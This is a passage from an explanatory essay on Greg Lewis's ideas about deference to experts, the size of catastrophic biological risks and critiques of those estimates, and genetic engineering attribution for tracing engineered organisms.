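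His first argument is about symmetry. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their evidence, but Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice only 40%. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favour either estimate and would settle on 60%. Lewis argued that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because they have no better reason than the outsider to favour one estimate. Adam may feel that averaging ignores his own evidence, but his 80% already includes it, so he would count it twice if he then leaned back towards his own view.

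The second argument is that averaging cancels out errors. If people's guesses scatter independently around the truth, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses. The average of ten guesses has about a third of the error of a single guess, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares.

Lewis admitted that simple averaging can also fail when people hold different evidence. Suppose two people each see one of two coins, and both coins show heads. Each says there is a 50% chance that both are heads, and the average is also 50%. But anyone who had seen tails would have said 0%, so once they hear each other's estimates, each can be certain that both are heads. Lewis treated this as an unusual case and expected a better rule to give roughly the same results as averaging. That seems too quick, because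 people often hold different evidence that points the same way. A group that averages its opinions may then end up less sure than it should be.

Lewis recommended following the experts where some people know much more than others. Someone with a sundial gains nothing by averaging its reading with an atomic clock's. If the experts agree, people should believe them, and if they are divided, nobody should be very confident. Showing that the experts are biased is not enough to justify ignoring them, because the critic may be just as biased and know less.

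In most fields, someone who thinks they have evidence that the experts lack should make it public and see whether the experts change their minds. Hazardous biological information is an exception, because publishing the evidence may itself cause harm.

Lewis applied the same caution to his own work. He thought he might be the world's leading expert on how many DALYs a doctor averts, because almost nobody else had studied it. But he trusted his estimate less than his own reasoning suggested he should, because a specialist could probably have done a better analysis.

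### Two kinds of belief

If everyone defers to everyone else, people can count the same opinion several times. Suppose Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%, and reports only the new figure. Charlie, whose own view is 40%, then averages 80%, 60% and 40% to get 60%, which counts Adam's opinion both directly and through Beatrice. If Beatrice had reported her original view, Charlie would have got 53%.

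Lewis therefore distinguished between what a person believes "by my lights", based on their own assessment of the evidence, and what they believe "all things considered", after allowing for everyone else's views. Beatrice can say that the chance is 40% by her lights but 60% all things considered. The first figure is usually more useful to tell other people, but the second is the one she should believe.

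Lewis used the same distinction to answer the objection that deference makes a group learn more slowly, because if everyone followed the experts, nobody would discover that the experts were wrong. He replied that researchers can develop and defend an unpopular theory by their own lights while accepting that, all things considered, it is probably mistaken. If many people do this, a few of them may find something new. He cited the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories but thinks that anyone given absolute power should follow the consensus.

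This works in principle, but Lewis doubted that many people could spend their lives on an idea they expected to fail. He accepted that the best researchers may need to be overconfident, and suggested that more cautious people could evaluate the findings. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it means a group may do better if some of its members ignore his advice.

Deference can also delay the acceptance of a correct new view, which matters most when the issue is as serious as slavery. Lewis replied that modesty also protects people from bad new ideas, which he thought were more common. Bad ideas may be more common, but one delay on such a serious issue could do more harm than avoiding many small mistakes would prevent.

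### Does modesty undermine itself?

Lewis acknowledged that most philosophers who have studied how people should respond to disagreement reject views as strong as his. A modest person should apparently defer to them and become less modest.

Lewis offered two replies, which he called incomplete. First, these philosophers may mean only that people are entitled to keep their own views, not that doing so makes them more accurate. But he acknowledged that this just moves the problem, because a modest person would also have to defer on whether accuracy is what matters. Second, many other theories, including milder forms of modesty, also have problems when applied to themselves. He proposed an exception, "Be modest, save for meta-epistemic norms about modesty itself", and admitted that it was inelegant.

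The second reply shows that the problem is common, but it does not justify the exception. Lewis would hardly let an economist exempt a favourite theory from expert opinion in the same way. He accepted that a proper solution might favour a more moderate view than his own. Even if people did not treat their own view as just one among many, the arguments from symmetry and averaging would still give them good reason to take disagreement seriously.

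It can also be hard to decide which experts to follow. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that a vastly more powerful bomb was impossible, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was possible. Choosing between them required some understanding of the question itself, but modesty is supposed to replace that kind of personal judgement. Lewis agreed that this weakens his case, but thought people could still look for clues, such as whether either group had persuaded the other.

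Lewis was more confident that effective altruists, including those he knew, were not modest enough. He complained that they dismissed outside experts too easily and deferred too much to a few admired figures within the movement. He wanted fewer dilettantes and more people who had spent years mastering one subject.

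## Catastrophic biological risks and tracing engineered organisms

Lewis made his main case for working on biological catastrophes in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, which 80,000 Hours published in March 2020 as COVID-19 was spreading around the world. He wrote it for people choosing a career, and discussed it the following month with Lempel and colleagues. As a longtermist, he counted an event as a global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) only if it threatened humanity's long-term future, which a very deadly pandemic might not do.

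### Why past pandemics fall short

Lewis's rough threshold for a catastrophic biological risk is the death of 10% of the world's population, or about 780 million people in 2020, though he called this guesswork. COVID-19 fell far short, with tens of millions of excess deaths over five years by Coefficient Giving's estimate, or under 1% of the population. Lewis excluded antibiotic resistance. One worst-case model projected 100 million deaths from it over 35 years, but humanity lived without antibiotics for most of its history.

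The Black Death is harder to exclude, because by Lewis's figures it killed 20 to 75 million people, about 10% of everyone alive. He still thought it fell short, since it never reached the Americas and did no visible lasting damage to civilisation as a whole. Diseases that European colonists took to the Americas helped cut Mexico's native population by about 80% in a century, but had little effect on the world total. The 1918 influenza reached almost everywhere and killed 2.5% to 5% of humanity, but changed history surprisingly little. Lewis therefore used 10% as the point at which he starts to worry about humanity's future, but did not use it to settle every case.

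He called these events "near-GCBRs". Each had some features of a true global catastrophe, and he knew of no law of nature that would stop a future pandemic from combining them.

### Nature and biotechnology

Lewis thought people were more likely than nature to cause such a pandemic. Modern humans have survived for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 10% chance of wiping them out in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.9^2,000, which is practically zero. At 0.1% a century it would be about 14%, and at 0.001% about 98%. Only survivors can make this argument, which complicates it, but Lewis thought it was still mostly right. It is weaker for disasters short of extinction, because written records of those go back only a few thousand years.

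Conditions have also changed. Air travel and huge livestock herds help new diseases to emerge and spread, while vaccines, sanitation and better general health protect people. One model suggested that if the 1918 influenza struck today, it would kill about 90% fewer of the people it infected. Lewis guessed that the natural risk had fallen overall and doubted that it could have risen enough to reach 1% this century.

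Biotechnology has no such record of safety, since people have understood it for only about a hundred years. Scientists have already recreated the 1918 virus, so someone could repeat one of the worst natural pandemics. Evolution favours organisms that reproduce well, not those that do the most harm, so a designer might make something worse than anything in nature. Lewis thought it optimistic to expect only familiar dangers, because most biotechnology has yet to be invented. He put the chance of a human-caused GCBR this century at around 1% or more.

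### Accidents and attacks

Lewis suspected that attacks were a greater danger than accidents, even though accidents should be much more common because most scientists mean well. His reason was that someone trying to cause a vast disaster is more likely to do so than someone who makes a mistake.

He told Lempel and colleagues that vehicles show a similar pattern. Far more people die in road accidents than in deliberate rammings, but a ramming usually kills more people than a crash, and many of the deadliest single events are deliberate. Aircraft accidents have killed more people in total than terrorist attacks using aircraft, but the deadliest single event was an attack. Lewis called this very loose evidence.

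The link between intent and the scale of harm is looser than Lewis allowed, because contagious organisms, unlike car crashes, can spread. Once such an organism is loose, the number of deaths depends largely on the organism, whether or not anyone meant to release it. The historical record is mixed. Japan's biological attacks on China in the Second World War killed hundreds of thousands of people. But the virus behind the 1977 influenza pandemic closely resembled strains from the 1950s, which suggests that human activity released it, and no known bioterrorist attack has affected nearly as many people as that pandemic.

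Lewis expected the danger to come first from states and other sophisticated groups. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty banning such weapons. As technology gets cheaper, less capable groups and individuals gain access to it, and there are many more of them. He hoped defences would improve before that happened.

### How large is the risk?

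Lewis did not calculate his figure of 1%. He did cite three models by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who had worked with him on information hazards, and they gave much lower figures for extinction. One assumes that the yearly chance of a bioterrorist attack killing at least N people is N^−0.5. For five billion deaths, this gives:

5,000,000,000^−0.5 ≈ 0.000014, or about 1 in 70,000 a year

Millett and Snyder-Beattie then assumed that one in ten events of this size would lead to extinction. That makes the risk of extinction about 1 in 700,000 a year, or 0.014% a century. A similar model of biological warfare gave 0.005%, and a model based on releases from laboratories gave between 0.00016% and 0.008%.

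Lewis thought these figures might be too low because they ignore trends that he believed were increasing the risk. But he saw a bigger problem in extrapolating from small attacks to one that kills most of humanity, where quite different factors may matter.

Experts in a small 2008 survey gave much higher figures. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction. For natural pandemics, the figures were 5% and 0.05%. Lewis advised giving the survey little weight. He was less worried than its respondents about both kinds of pandemic, but agreed that the engineered kind was more dangerous.

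### Doubts about the estimates

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued at length that effective altruists exaggerate such risks. His *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023) examined an estimate by Toby Ord, who had helped draw Lewis into effective altruism. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at one in 30.

| Source | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
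| 2008 survey | Engineered pandemic kills a billion people by 2100 | 10% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 | 3.3% |
| 2008 survey | Extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 | 2% |
| Lewis | Human-caused GCBR this century | About 1% or more |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Extinction from bioterrorism, per century | 0.014% |

Thorstad accepted most of Ord's facts about laboratory leaks, weapons programmes and cheaper biotechnology, but did not think they justified an estimate of one in 30. The Soviet programme was large but apparently never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. A thousand-page report for the American government on gain-of-function research modelled at most 80 million deaths. Thorstad said that most experts were deeply sceptical, so anyone proposing such a high figure needed a detailed argument for it.

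Some readers replied to Thorstad that a weapons programme in 2085 would have far better technology than the Soviet one, and that nobody can have evidence about it yet. That is true, but it justifies uncertainty rather than any particular number. Others questioned his claims about experts, since he had relied on two papers with seven authors between them and a panel of four.

An earlier forecasting tournament did not settle the matter either. Its biology experts put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 1%, while its superforecasters cut their figure from 0.1% to 0.01%. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* describes the biology group as just 12 graduate students. The group's final estimate for any catastrophic engineered pandemic was 0.8%, which is inconsistent with its higher estimate for extinction, since extinction would also be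 a catastrophe.

Lewis had already conceded much of what Thorstad argued. He wrote that experts seemed substantially sceptical and gave their reasons: people who work on a danger have an interest in stressing it, the worst pandemics are rare, medicine has improved, and bioterrorism kills almost nobody in a typical year. Many weapons programmes had also failed because of practical problems that better science would only partly solve. He told Lempel and colleagues that his case meant "betting against the track record", and that he had objected to such arguments in other fields.

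His estimate is also more cautious than Ord's, because it is lower and covers disasters that humanity would survive. But Thorstad's main complaint applies to it too, since Lewis gave reasons for worrying about biotechnology and then a number, without connecting them. The estimate also fits awkwardly with his essay on modesty, which implies that he should move towards the sceptics if they are the majority. The evidence for ranking human-made risks above natural ones is much better than the evidence for the 1% figure.

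### Is it worth working on?

80,000 Hours ranked catastrophic biological risks among the world's most pressing problems. It rated their scale as very large, the area as "somewhat neglected" and progress as moderately achievable. The world was spending billions of dollars a year on biosecurity, including about $3 billion that the American government planned to spend in 2019. Much of this money did little about the most extreme risks, so Lewis counted the total as equivalent to about $1 billion a year of well-targeted spending. Work on AI safety then received only tens of millions.

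Lewis found signs of neglect in the treaty that bans biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention had about three full-time staff, a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's, and no means of checking whether its members complied. He suggested that countries could adopt a rule from export control, under which members of a group refuse any request that another member has already refused. Applied to hazardous research, this rule would counter the unilateralist's curse, because one funder's or journal's refusal would bind the rest.

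The value of such work depends heavily on how much future people count. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that a $250 billion programme to cut the extinction risk by a hundredth would cost between $0.13 and $1,600 for each year of healthy life gained, including the lives of people not yet born. Lewis's version counted only people whose lives would be cut short, and assumed a higher risk and cheaper measures. He got $1,500 to $26,000, still comparable with what rich countries pay for healthcare.

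Thorstad (2023) argued in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that calculations of the first kind often ignore other dangers. If humanity has a 10% chance of dying out from other causes in every century, preventing one extinction adds about ten centuries on average, not millions of years. This objection applies much less to Lewis's second calculation, which leaves out future generations but still relies on his figure of 1%.

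Lewis ranked biological risks below AI and probably above nuclear weapons. One reason for ranking them below AI is that most biological catastrophes would leave survivors. Even a pandemic that killed 99% of people would leave about 78 million, more than were alive in prehistory, and the survivors would know far more. If civilisation reliably recovers from such disasters, a longtermist should worry more about dangers likelier to cause extinction, such as AI. Lewis was not sure that it would recover, or that whatever replaced it would handle later dangers equally well.

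He did not think the gap between biosecurity and AI was large enough to decide most careers. He advised people with a background suited to biosecurity to try it before considering AI, and usually to start by mastering an established discipline. He preferred improving existing health and security programmes to building a separate field, because a small change in how governments spend billions could do more than a new project. He warned newcomers to be discreet, since even general advice about biological threats might help an attacker. People had repeatedly checked his article for such hazards.

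### COVID-19

Lewis gave more cautious advice about the pandemic itself. By April 2020 he thought COVID-19 was perhaps "the least neglected topic on the planet", and that it was too late to have an unusually large effect by acting early. He therefore advised people without relevant expertise to be slow to leave other important work for it. He faced a similar choice himself, and had not decided whether to return to the wards.

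He told Lempel and colleagues that effective altruists had done well overall, having recognised the danger before most people. But their overconfidence had annoyed him so much that he considered distancing himself from the movement. Some had accused the British government of missing basic points that its scientific advisers had considered weeks earlier. Others recommended cloth masks without mentioning a trial in which health workers who wore them did worse than a comparison group. Lewis admitted that many people in the comparison group had worn medical masks, so the trial did not show that cloth masks were harmful, but he objected to people giving advice before they had looked at the evidence.

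### Tracing an engineered organism

Lewis wanted research that would help defenders without giving attackers ideas, and he named genetic engineering attribution as a promising example. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (Lewis, Jordan and colleagues, December 2020) made the case for it. Lewis's 17 co-authors included the Harvard geneticist George Church, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

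Investigators of a suspicious outbreak can look at where it happened and who was affected, use informers and intercepted messages, or study the organism itself. Studying the organism helped the FBI identify the laboratory that probably produced the anthrax mailed to Americans in 2001. If someone has engineered the organism, its genetic sequence may provide a further clue.

Genetic engineers can usually reach the same result in many ways, and their choices depend on their training, habits and resources. Together, these choices form what Lewis and colleagues called a "methodological signature", rather like a writer's style. Researchers can train a machine-learning program on thousands of sequences of known origin to link patterns to laboratories, then use it to estimate where a new sequence came from.

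In 2018 such a program identified the right laboratory 48% of the time. By 2020 Ethan Alley, one of Lewis's co-authors, and colleagues had reached 70% when choosing among more than 1,000 laboratories. They used a public collection of plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that scientists often engineer and share. The collection held 70,000 submissions from 37 countries. Their program could also estimate the confidence of its predictions and suggest the country of origin, which might help investigators even when it could not identify the laboratory.

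Lewis and colleagues expected better attribution to help hold those responsible to account. It might also deter others. Some states may be drawn to biological weapons because they are hard to trace, and careless laboratories may take fewer risks if they expect to be caught. Clearing the innocent could matter just as much, because a country that wrongly believed an enemy had attacked it might go to war.

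The method also does not restrict research, and it can help scientists get credit for their designs. Governments often alarm their rivals when they study dangerous organisms for defence, but a tool for identifying designers is harder to turn into a weapon. The method should improve as engineers publish more sequences for programs to learn from.

But 70% accuracy is far from proof. The program was also trained on the work of scientists who published openly and had no reason to hide. An attacker might try to disguise the design or frame someone else, and nobody knows how well the method would work then. Lewis and colleagues replied that even a successful disguise would take effort and leave the attacker at some risk of discovery.

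The method also cannot show whether an organism was engineered, and investigators who used it on a natural one might identify a designer who did not exist. Detecting engineering requires separate tools, whose development the American intelligence research agency IARPA was already funding. Even a correct match identifies only the designer, who may not be the person who released the organism. The threat of exposure will not deter a group that intends to claim responsibility.

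This makes attribution most useful against the states that Lewis expected to pose the greatest danger at first, because they have the most to lose from exposure. But they are also the best equipped to hide their work. The case for attribution is stronger for accidents at ordinary laboratories, whose staff have usually not tried to disguise their work. In 2020 Lewis and colleagues described the technique as an early proof of principle, and wanted its developers to work with forensic and defence agencies to learn what investigators needed.

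### Later writing

In February 2021 Lewis published *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* on the Effective Altruism Forum, which addresses the worry that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of their actions well enough to choose between them. He had outlined the argument to Lempel and colleagues the year before. He said people should still act on their best estimate of the expected results, and convey deep uncertainty by saying how easily new evidence would change that estimate. By that standard, his 1% estimate is worth acting on but could easily change.

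*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, thanks Greg Lewis among the many specialists whose discussions and interviews informed it.
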